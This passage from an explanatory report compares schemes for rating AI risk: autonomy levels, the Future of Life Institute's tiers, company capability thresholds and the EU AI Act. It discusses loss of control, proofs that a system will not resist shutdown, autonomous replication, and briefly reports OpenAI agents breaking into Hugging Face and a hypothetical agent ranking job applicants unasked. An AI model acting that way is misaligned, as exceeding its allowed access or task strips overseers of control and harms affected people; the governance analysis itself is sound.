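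Products on the market vary widely in autonomy. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used the five user roles to rate 30 agents available at the end of 2025. ChatGPT Agent ranged from level 2 to level 4 depending on the request. HubSpot's Breeze agents operated at levels 1 to 3 during setup and at level 5 once they were responding automatically to events. Perplexity's Comet, an agent built into a web browser, worked at levels 4 and 5. Morris and colleagues had expected full autonomy to become practical only with Exceptional AGI or ASI, but companies released fully autonomous products before either existed. Staufer and colleagues also found that four of the 30 agents could act autonomously but had no documented way to be stopped. For such products, whether users can stop the agent may matter more to control than how intelligent the model is.

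### The tiers that count strong properties

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) proposes rules based on separate ratings. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against uncontrolled AI, reads AGI as "autonomous general intelligence" and asks whether a system is strong in each of autonomy, generality and intelligence. Strong autonomy means carrying out long or complex real-world tasks without significant oversight. Strong generality means a wide scope, the ability to do tasks the system wasn't specifically trained for, and a significant ability to learn new ones. Strong intelligence, which roughly corresponds to performance, means matching human experts at the system's best tasks or, if the system is general, across a broad range of tasks.

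| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No strong property | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | One strong property | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities, including attempts to make the system fail |
| 2 | Two strong properties | Registration with a national authority | Official approval of an assessment showing that the risk of major harm is below a set number |
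| 3 | All three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Official certification of a formal proof that the system meets its specifications, including controllability and a permanent off switch |
| 4 | Computing power above a set limit | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist affiliated with the institute, gives the fullest argument for counting how many of these properties a system has. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that AI is most dangerous when it combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. So far only humans combine all three, and a machine that did so could replace people. If a system lacks one, people keep some control over it. A brilliant adviser that can't act needs someone to carry out its advice, a self-driving car works in only one field, and a capable person can outdo a mediocre assistant. Aguirre would make developers liable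 for any harm from systems with all three properties, even if they had taken reasonable care, and would relax that rule for systems that lacked one.

This explains why permanent loss of control might require all three properties, but other disasters can happen with fewer. The computer virus that worried Turchin and Denkenberger would have only two, since it would be autonomous and highly skilled but narrow.

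The tier 4 limit does not depend on the three properties. It applies to any model whose training takes more than 10²⁷ FLOP (basic arithmetic operations) or that runs at more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Aguirre estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to produce text at human speed, so the second limit would allow roughly 10,000 to 100,000 copies to work together. According to Epoch AI, the first model to pass 10²⁶ FLOP in training, a tenth of the training limit, was probably xAI's Grok-3 in February 2025. Aguirre concedes that computing power is only a rough guide to capability, and capability only a rough guide to risk. He also cites a finding that the computation needed for image recognition of a given quality has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of all AI, developers could match a model at the limit with about a tenth of the computation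 after two and a half years.

### The five systems under both schemes

The two schemes give the following results. Several entries involve judgement, and the paragraphs after the table explain them.

| System | Level and column | Autonomy level | Strong properties | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | 5, narrow | 2 | Intelligence | 1 |
| COMPAS | 1 or 2, narrow | 2 | Probably none | 0, possibly 1 |
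| Knight Capital's program | 0 or 1, narrow | None fits | Autonomy | 1 |
| GPT-3 | 1, general | 2 | Generality | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 or 2, general | 2 in a chat, 4 as a coding agent | All three | 3 |

Morris and colleagues put AlphaFold at level 5 for skill because it outperforms the world's top scientists at one task. A biologist submits a sequence and gets back a structure, so the program acts as a consultant, which is autonomy level 2. Oddly, Morris and colleagues list protein folding as an example of autonomy level 4, perhaps because they were thinking of AI that leads a whole research project. The Future of Life Institute counts AlphaFold as having only one of three properties, since it is intelligent but neither autonomous nor general.

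COMPAS has one job, so it is narrow. It reaches skill level 2 only if it predicts reoffending at least as well as the median person who assesses defendants for a living. Courts consult it, which again suggests autonomy level 2, and the risk of too much trust listed at that level clearly applies to a judge who relies heavily on the score. In the count, COMPAS is weak in autonomy, because judges make the decisions, and weak in generality. Its total is therefore zero unless its intelligence is strong, which requires matching human experts, a standard the Future of Life Institute sets high enough to exclude GPT-4.

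Knight Capital's program belongs at level 1 if a simple rule-based system counts as AI, and otherwise at level 0 with calculators. Its autonomy is harder to rate. Level 0 is wrong because no person was doing the trading. Level 5 matches its lack of supervision, but Morris and colleagues assume that an AI at that level can act as people intend and consult them when necessary. The program could do neither, and their scale has no place for software that people leave unsupervised before it is trustworthy. The Future of Life Institute names trading bots as an example of strong autonomy. The program's total on that scheme is one, for autonomy alone, because it follows fixed rules and does a single job. However, Aguirre defines AI as software that learns from data, which would exclude the program from the scheme.

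GPT-3 goes in the general column at level 1 because it could try many tasks but was often unreliable. It acted only when someone gave it text. The Future of Life Institute places it in tier 1 for its generality alone.

Claude Fable 5.2 clearly belongs in the general column, but its skill level is uncertain. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes leading systems as matching or beating experts on standard tests in many professional and scientific subjects while failing at some basic tasks. Level 2 requires the skill of a median professional at most tasks. Hong found that Fable 5.2 fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee, but one research group's office work is a small sample of all cognitive tasks. The model fits autonomy level 4 when it works for days as a coding agent on loosely defined projects. Morris and colleagues expected that level to require Expert AGI in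 most cases, but allowed that general systems could work more independently in their strongest fields.

Fable 5.2 counts as strong in autonomy because of those long projects, and its generality isn't in doubt. Its intelligence is debatable if the standard is ordinary office work. However, the Future of Life Institute rated OpenAI's o3, a model from early 2025, as strong mainly because of its test results, and Fable 5.2 has since solved open problems in physics. By that precedent, it has all three properties and belongs in tier 3. It would move to tier 4 if its training took more than 10²⁷ FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports Anthropic's statement that its frontier models have mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A commenter replied that Fable may be an exception.

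### What the count leaves out, and how its defenders might reply

Three yes-or-no answers can combine in eight ways, but adding them up gives only four possible totals. Three of the eight combinations lead to tier 1, and AlphaFold, GPT-3 and Knight's program are examples of one each. A wrong protein structure from AlphaFold does nothing until a scientist acts on it, while Knight's program did its damage before anyone could stop it, yet both are in tier 1. Tier 2 also groups dissimilar systems, since the institute's own examples list both o3 and MuZero, a program that learns to play games, as strong in generality and intelligence.

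Defenders could answer that the tiers decide only what kind of evidence a company must provide. The Future of Life Institute compares them to the five classes into which US law sorts drugs, where two drugs in one class can have very different effects. An audit of AlphaFold might be much quicker than one of a trading program. This is a fair defence of the tiers as a way to organize regulation, but it also means that a system's tier is a poor guide to how dangerous it is, because the auditors still have to find that out.

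Some of these cases differ in a property that the count leaves out. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate efficacy, a system's power to change its surroundings, and distinguish an AI that recommends trades from one that can carry out trades worth millions of dollars. On their scale of 0 to 5, AlphaGo scores 1 because it affects only a game, and a Waymo car scores 4. They present each system as a profile of four ratings and don't add them up, so a high efficacy score stays visible.

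COMPAS is a more serious problem for the count. Its record on prejudice doesn't affect its tier, and it probably faces no requirements. Evidence that it predicts reoffending as well as an expert would move it to tier 1, where it would be audited, but evidence that it predicts poorly would keep it in tier 0. The less accurate tool would therefore get less scrutiny, even though it poses a greater risk to defendants.

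A defender of the tiers would probably reply that they address large-scale danger and that other laws should deal with unfair court decisions, and Aguirre takes this position. He lists judicial matters among the places where automation may violate legal or moral principles, and he wants to extend existing law to cover them. He would also give extra scrutiny to some especially risky applications, such as using an AI with expert knowledge of viruses, even if the AI were narrow and passive. Both answers are sensible, but they depend on how people use a system, which the three properties don't measure.

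If autonomy is a design choice, a version of Fable 5.2 that only answers questions should count as strong only in breadth and skill, and so fall into tier 2. Aguirre doubts that such limits would last, because it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. His version of the tiers therefore treats autonomy as strong if someone could easily add it, which would put the question-answering version back in tier 3. His wording is safer if users can remove the limits, but it leaves out a real precaution if the developer controls access and can enforce them.

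For Tier 3, the Future of Life Institute also wants a mathematical proof that the system is controllable, including proof that it will never resist being turned off. No developer has achieved this for a model like Fable 5.2. Aguirre wrote in 2025 that such proofs worked only for quite short programs and simple properties, and hoped that AI would extend them. AI has since become far better at writing proofs, but someone would first have to define "resist" exactly for a system that writes its own programs and directs hundreds of helpers. The institute would prefer AI to write new software that people can verify, in place of neural networks that they can't. Such software might eventually meet the requirement, but it wouldn't make Fable 5.2 legal.

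Defenders would probably accept this result. They want to stop companies from deploying such systems until someone can show that the systems are controllable, and they believe that more limited tools can provide almost all of AI's benefits. Aguirre's own version of tier 3 is somewhat less demanding. It replaces the proof with a safety case, a documented argument that the risk of major harm stays below an authorized level. A developer could at least attempt one for Fable 5.2, but would have to guarantee in it that the model is aligned with human values and withstands malicious use.

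## The view that dangerous abilities should be rated instead of types

The three-property count puts AlphaFold and Knight Capital's program in the same tier because it leaves out the harm a system could do. The largest AI companies instead keep short lists of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and test their new models for them. A model that crosses the threshold for any one capability needs extra safeguards, whether or not it counts as general.

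### The case for rating one ability at a time

A model's abilities improve at different rates. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains the two levels the company uses to rate dangerous abilities. At High, a model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and at Critical it could open new ones. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the company's two November models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, are both Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, but only Astra is High for AI self-improvement. Calling both models "general" would hide how their ratings vary by ability and differ from each other.

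Waiting for a model to become general could also mean acting too late. GPT-6.2 Astra, which fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee, isn't AGI by the stricter definitions, but OpenAI rates it as able to attack well-protected software. A government that tied its precautions to AGI would have none in place against such attacks.

Anthropic revised its own rules in line with this view. Its first policy, in 2023, used "AI Safety Levels" for both models and safeguards. According to the changelog in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company limited the term to safeguards in 2024 so that it could match them to specific capabilities "rather than broad model categories". A single scale works badly for a model that is far ahead in biology and far behind in AI research, because it brings in precautions too late for biology or too early for AI research.

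### How a threshold works

A company begins with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm and how. It then tests how well the AI does the tasks this would involve. The threshold is the level of ability at which the AI's help would matter, and the required safeguard is what the company must do when the AI reaches that level.

OpenAI went through these steps in public with Astra, then an unreleased model. Under OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model meets the Critical threshold if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra met this threshold. The company moved work on the model into more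 isolated environments, paused internal activities that didn't meet the new security rules, and began monitoring all uses of Astra as an agent. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model did meet the threshold. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra at the same rating, so a Critical rating leads to stronger safeguards but doesn't prohibit release.

OpenAI acted before it was sure, which is sensible because capability tests are imprecise. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one exploratory test, Bio-Probe, in which the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. It uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. If each result were a yes-or-no question, someone tossing a coin would get at least 14 right about 9% of the time. Anthropic has a similar difficulty measuring AI research ability. When it decided in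 February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for that ability, it admitted that ruling the threshold out increasingly required subjective judgments (Anthropic, 2026).

Safeguards need to be tested separately from abilities. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) found no distinct jump in the model's biological capabilities. But an early version with its outer filters switched off rarely refused requests related to evading biosecurity screening. Versions with the full set of safeguards refused these requests throughout testing, so the outer filters had hidden a weakness in the model itself. OpenAI later supplied a version that refused every such request.

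### Biological and chemical weapons in three frameworks

Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4 of July 2026, has two thresholds for these weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic's safeguards for this level include classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), exemptions for trusted users, and rewards for people who find ways around the protections. The higher threshold concerns new weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. A model crosses this threshold if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists it would otherwise have to recruit.

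OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), still the latest version, sets similar thresholds. A model rated High can meaningfully help people with basic training create a known threat. A model rated Critical can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering process without people. High models need adequate safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

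Both companies compare a model's help with what people could do using older technology. OpenAI's baseline is the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's higher threshold assumes a world with only the best AI models of 2023. These older baselines matter because small gains add up. If each new model raised a novice's chance of success by two percentage points over the model before it, the chance would rise by ten points after five models, but a company that compared each model only with its predecessor would never see an increase of more than two.

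Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, uses Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version, a model reached the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons when its help to people with low to medium resources would add expected harm on a severe scale. This definition depends on harm as well as ability, so Google has to judge who would use the model and what they would manage to do. The 2026 revision added "Tracked Capability Levels" in some fields. A review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the addition but finds that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgment.

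### Narrow systems with dangerous abilities

In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals described an experiment with a program they normally used to look for new medicines. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons. The researchers made none of them, so the predictions for the new molecules remain untested, and anyone who wanted to use one as a weapon would still have to produce and spread it. But a program with no general intelligence had quickly done one step of weapons development.

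Biological design tools raise the same concern. They propose proteins or genetic sequences with properties a scientist has chosen, which is useful for making drugs and enzymes. Companies that sell made-to-order DNA screen their orders for dangerous sequences. In 2025, Bruce Wittmann and colleagues reported in a Microsoft-led study that design tools could produce altered versions of harmful proteins that some screening software missed. The software's makers then updated it to detect most of the versions it had missed.

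Whether such tools cross a threshold depends on how much of the process the threshold covers. The 2022 program would cross a threshold for designing toxic molecules, but not Anthropic's higher threshold, which covers the whole process from design to dissemination. However, a person could use a narrow tool for the design and a chatbot for advice on the rest, and the two together would be more dangerous than either looks alone.

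The company frameworks also apply only to the companies' own models. OpenAI does test its specialized models, and its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) shows that it checked this life-science model for all three of its tracked capabilities. A small drug company has no such framework, so its models fall outside these rules even though the case for rating abilities applies to them too.

### Which of the three risks the frameworks cover

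| Company | Loss of control | Security vulnerabilities | Prejudice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Thresholds for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and for automated research | No threshold, but safeguards must resist users' tricks and theft of the model | No threshold |
| OpenAI | Threshold for AI self-improvement | No threshold for the model's own weaknesses; one for its ability to attack other software | No threshold |
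| Google DeepMind | Levels for misalignment and AI research, now in one category | As for OpenAI | No threshold |

All three companies at least partly cover loss of control. Under its framework, OpenAI tracks self-improvement but leaves autonomous replication in a category for further research. Autonomous replication means that a model copies itself and keeps running without permission.

The cybersecurity thresholds concern misuse, and a model's own weaknesses matter mainly because an attacker could use them to get past its safeguards. Anthropic's policy has no cyberattack threshold, although the company judged Fable 5.2 capable enough to need safeguards against such attacks. Two companies can agree that an ability is dangerous but disagree about whether it should have a threshold.

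None of the three sets a threshold for prejudice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026 that uses terms from European rules for general-purpose models, adds tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control but none for prejudice. Anthropic's policy covers only catastrophic risks, and the company addresses other concerns through its rules for users and its research on AI's effects on society.

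### Rating expected harm instead of ability

An ability does no harm until someone uses it. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, argue that tiers should rest on expected harm, which combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. An assessor would have to consider the users' skills and the surroundings as well as the model. For misuse, a simple version of the calculation is:

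extra attacks per year = people who would try × increase in each person's chance of success

The number of attacks a model leads to can change even when its ability stays the same. In an invented example, a model has 100 million users, one in 10 million of whom would attempt an attack each year, and it raises each attacker's chance of success from 0.1% to 1%. That gives 10 × 0.009, or 0.09 extra successful attacks a year, about one every 11 years. If sellers of dangerous materials stopped nine out of ten of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the figure would drop to 0.009. If the company instead let only 10,000 people use the model, with the same share of attackers, it would drop to 0.000009.

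Caputo and colleagues accept that ability tests are easier to run and avoid much of the guesswork. But they object that such tests can miss dangers in a model with uneven skills, leave out what happens if safeguards fail, and show only the minimum a model can do. They think numerical estimates suit cyberattacks best, because victims already report incidents and small harms will probably appear before large ones. For harms that are hard to quantify, they would define tiers by scenarios, and use ability alone only when scenarios won't work either. They consider damage to fundamental rights hard to quantify, so prejudice may have a place in their scheme.

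They also want assessors to weigh benefits against risks, but concede that nobody can yet measure the benefits well enough. Nobody can yet measure well enough how many people would attempt an attack, either. A company that didn't want to add safeguards could choose a low estimate, and outsiders would struggle to prove it wrong. A threshold based on abilities is cruder, but it is harder for a company to dispute.

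Companies have moved some way towards this approach. Anthropic now publishes regular assessments of overall risk. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, but lists among its limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

### Who sets the thresholds, and what they miss

The companies that want to sell the models also write the thresholds, and they have loosened their commitments. OpenAI once promised to release nothing above "medium risk". Fortune (2025) reported that it later said it would release high-risk models with suitable precautions, and would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards weren't ready in time. The current policy separates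 Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't promise to follow alone. The company now commits to delay only in certain cases, such as when it has clear evidence that it leads every competitor.

Anthropic has also revised its thresholds for new biological and chemical weapons, in May 2026, and for automated AI research, in April and again in July. A model now crosses the research threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. If computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, the usual gain is 3 × 3, or ninefold, and the doubled rate gives 9 × 9, or 81-fold. METR's October estimate for Anthropic, roughly twice the earlier pace,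 is almost exactly at this threshold, so whether the company has crossed it could depend on how the threshold is worded.

Anthropic replies that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would determine how fast AI develops. It also argues that policies have to change as people learn more, and it publishes a log of its revisions. New knowledge is a good reason to revise thresholds, but a weaker reason to let a company that profits from the result decide how to revise them.

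Thresholds can still lead a company to slow development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, and its largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI acted partly because Astra might be rated Critical and partly because OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. That same month, OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, according to a *Financial Times* report that Constantin discusses in *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

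Outside reviewers have found the frameworks vague. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means that much of the shortfall has causes other than immature science. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and most scored near zero on looking for unknown risks.

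These scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do, and they predate the 2026 revisions. The benchmark came from a paper by some of the same researchers, three of whom also worked on the Oxford memo, so the two critiques are less independent than they look.

A harm that isn't on the list gets no threshold. The Decoder reports that OpenAI tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that these criteria cover only specific, measurable things someone has already thought of. Prejudice is plausible and often measurable, but it is hardly novel, and it usually harms people one decision at a time.

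Defenders can reply, as Aguirre does for the tiers, that other rules should deal with everyday harms. That is reasonable if those rules exist and someone enforces them, but a model can pass every test in these frameworks and still treat people unfairly.

### The five systems by dangerous ability

| System | Biological or chemical weapons | Cyberattacks | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Probably below any threshold, but worth testing | None | None |
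| COMPAS | None | None | None |
| Knight Capital's program | None | None | None |
| GPT-3 | Below | Below | Below |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | High enough to need safeguards | High enough to need safeguards | Close to the threshold |

Fable 5.2 is much easier to place by rating its dangerous abilities than by using the three-row table. Its twin, Mythos 5.2, gets the same ability ratings, but the Oxford proposal could put the two in different tiers because their safeguards and users differ.

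Rating dangerous abilities gives AlphaFold more attention than its place in the narrow row would suggest. It doesn't plan or produce weapons, so it probably falls well short of any company's threshold, but an assessor would at least check. GPT-3 could discuss biology and write a little code, but too unreliably to help an attacker much.

Knight Capital's program has none of the dangerous capabilities the frameworks list. OpenAI counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Knight's loss would have had to be more than 200 times larger to reach even $100 billion. The frameworks cover what a model could help someone do on purpose or could do in pursuit of its own aims, so they leave out accidents like Knight's botched software update.

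Under this view, no version of COMPAS would cross a threshold, however unfair its scores, because sorting people by risk is an ordinary ability and the harm depends on how a court uses the scores.

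## The view that the use of a system should be rated instead of the system

Defenders of a fourth view argue that risk belongs to the use of a system, so a risk-benefit table should list uses in its rows. A COMPAS score, for example, harms nobody until someone acts on it. A criminologist could run the program on closed cases to study reoffending without making any defendant worse off. In a bail hearing, a score from the same program that is too high could help keep a person in jail.

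### Why the setting matters

A model can make the same number of errors in two uses but cause much more harm in one of them. Suppose a language model misreads 2% of the documents it sorts. If a museum uses it to sort 10,000 old letters, it misfiles about 200, which a curator can move later. If an immigration office uses it to sort 10,000 asylum applications, it also misreads about 200, but some of those applicants could be deported to a country where they are in danger. The applicants didn't choose the system and may be unable to get the decision reversed.

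Misuse depends on the setting too. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) describe an attacker who uses a model to search social media profiles, choose an employee to target and write that person a convincing email. A recruiter could make each of those requests for legitimate reasons, and the model often lacks the information to distinguish the attacker from the recruiter. They would therefore put the main defences elsewhere, such as in filters on incoming email.

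Tests of a system can give a poor idea of how it will work in practice. Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed about two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on doctors having spotted the illness first.

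### How EU law sorts systems by use

The European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024, is the most developed scheme of this kind. It defines risk as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk.

| Category | Consequence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Nobody may sell or use a system for this | Scraping faces from the internet to build a recognition database |
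| High-risk | The provider must control risks, check data and test the system | Software that sorts job applications |
| Transparency duties | The provider or user must disclose that AI is involved | A program that generates realistic images |
| Minimal | No special duties | A spam filter |

The same technique can fall into different categories depending on how it is used. The rules prohibit employers from using software to infer workers' emotions from their faces. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement*, a set of worked examples, treats similar software as high-risk if police use it to judge whether a suspect is telling the truth. Neither rule applies if a police force uses it to detect tiredness in its own officers for health and safety reasons.

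Classification starts from the system's intended purpose, which the provider (usually the developer) sets out in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows how the assignment works:

1. If the purpose matches one of the prohibited practices, the system is illegal.
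2. If the system is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety assessment, the system is high-risk.
3. It is also high-risk if its purpose appears in *Annex III*, a list covering eight areas that include education, employment, border control and justice.
4. A system on that list can escape the category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task. This exemption never applies to profiling, which means automatically evaluating a person's characteristics or behaviour.
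5. Any other system has transparency duties or no special duties.

A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasons and register the system. The Commission would exempt software that checks whether a probation officer has filled in every field of a form, but not software that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime.

Some of these distinctions are debatable. Software that predicts where burglaries will happen is not on the high-risk list because it rates places, not people. But a place can stand in for a group of people, as in Bostrom and Yudkowsky's example of the bank that relied on addresses. Residents of a neighbourhood where the software predicts many burglaries may see many more police.

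The duties for high-risk systems address all three risks. People must be able to oversee the system, which relates to loss of control, and the provider must protect it against attack. The provider must also examine its data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination. The 2026 amendments let more companies process sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, when they strictly need it to find and correct bias. Neither the three-property count nor the company thresholds cover prejudice as thoroughly. The Commission must also consider the size and likelihood of a use's benefits before adding it to the list.

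Most of these duties are not yet in force. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026, and postponed the rules for listed high-risk uses by 16 months. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives these dates:

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
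| August 2, 2026 | Transparency duties; enforcement of the rules already in force, including those for models |
| December 2, 2026 | A ban on systems that make sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. A scheme based on use needs detailed standards because "check the data" means something different for exam marking than for surgery.

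### Why the law also has a class for models

The Commission's original 2021 proposal rated only uses. The Parliament and the Council later added a chapter on general-purpose models. These models have no single purpose to check against a list of uses, and a flaw in one can spread to every product that other companies build on it.

Some general-purpose models face stricter rules because they are classed as having systemic risk. In the law, this term means large-scale risks that come from the abilities of the most advanced models and can spread through the products built on them. *Recital 110*, part of the legislators' statement of reasons, explains that these risks grow with a model's capabilities and reach, and can arise at any point in its life.

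Under *Article 51*, a model belongs in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that this is true of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundredth of the limit at which the Future of Life Institute would prohibit a model. A common estimate for a language model is:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × pieces of text

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each piece of text, training takes about six operations per parameter, two to process the text and four to learn from it. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion pieces of text, so its training took roughly 3.2 × 10²³ operations (FLOP). The threshold is about 32 times higher.

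Legislators knew that computation was only an approximation. *Recital 111* calls for adjusting the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and for adding direct tests of capability. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a provider above the threshold can try to show that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, taking into account its number of users, its autonomy and the tools it can use. These criteria make the rating depend partly on the setting in which the model is used.

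A voluntary Code of Practice tells providers how to meet their duties. Its safety chapter, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, requires them always to assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Prejudice isn't one of the four systemic risks, although Recital 110 lists harmful bias and discrimination among the risks that models can create. Providers could still include it, because they must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. In practice, the law handles prejudice mainly through its list of uses and handles mass harm mainly through its rules for models.

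The Commission has been able to enforce the model rules since August 2026, but it has few people to check what companies tell it. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit has 36 staff.

### AI as a normal technology

In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor give the broadest defence of this view. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool that people and institutions can keep under control, and they reject the idea that it is a separate, potentially superintelligent species. A normal technology can still be important, since they count electricity and the internet as examples. They offer "normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation for how to treat AI.

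The argument for rating uses depends on separating a system's capability from its power to change its surroundings, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call efficacy. That power comes largely from what people connect the system to. Knight Capital's program had very little capability, but it could do great damage because the firm had linked it directly to the stock market. A far more capable model without that link couldn't have placed an order.

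Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish the invention of a method, its development into useful products, and the spread of those products, which each happen at their own pace. Adoption in areas where mistakes are dangerous can lag decades behind what the technology can do, because organizations have to change how they work and satisfy regulators. They argue that a high score on a professional exam is therefore weak evidence that AI will soon replace the profession. The delay also gives people a chance to find failures in minor tasks before they trust a system with major ones.

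On this view, people can control an AI system through audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. Control then doesn't depend on building a model whose goals are always right. These methods are familiar in computer security and engineering, and most apply to a particular deployment.

Rapid progress in 2026 hasn't led the two to abandon this position. But in the July keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argued that the framework is correct unless a discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement. This condition matters because of the faster progress that METR found at Anthropic. A developer can also use a new model in its own research immediately, without waiting for hospitals or courts to adopt it, so slow adoption offers little protection in this case.

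In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organization to study what slows AI's effects on society. They regard AI as transformative but expect the speed of its effects to depend on how quickly people and organizations change. They want other defences in addition to aligning models, and think the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

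Critics think this underestimates what AI will be able to do. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) argues that the dispute comes down to whether AI will eventually cover the full range of human abilities, and sees no reason why it wouldn't, even for managing other AIs. This doesn't quite answer Narayanan and Kapoor, who can accept very capable AI and still expect slow change, but it does challenge their reasons for expecting it. Capable AI could remove delays in organizations that lack people to test and install new software, but it may not help much where a regulator must approve the change or patients must agree to it.

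Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, argues that the names of the three types distort people's understanding and misdirect public concern. The complaint is fair when debate about distant machines draws attention away from a court's use of a risk score. It is weaker as a reason to ignore future systems, because a system with a misleading name can still be dangerous.

### Agents with no fixed use, and harm before release

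It may not be possible to rate a general agent's use in advance. Suppose a manager tells Fable 5.2 to fill a vacancy. The agent writes an advertisement, which raises few concerns, and then decides to rank the applicants, which is a high-risk use in the EU. Anthropic didn't sell it for that purpose, and the manager didn't ask for a ranking. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, a company that turns someone else's system to a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties under EU law. But the manager's company can't carry out those duties if it doesn't know what the agent has done.

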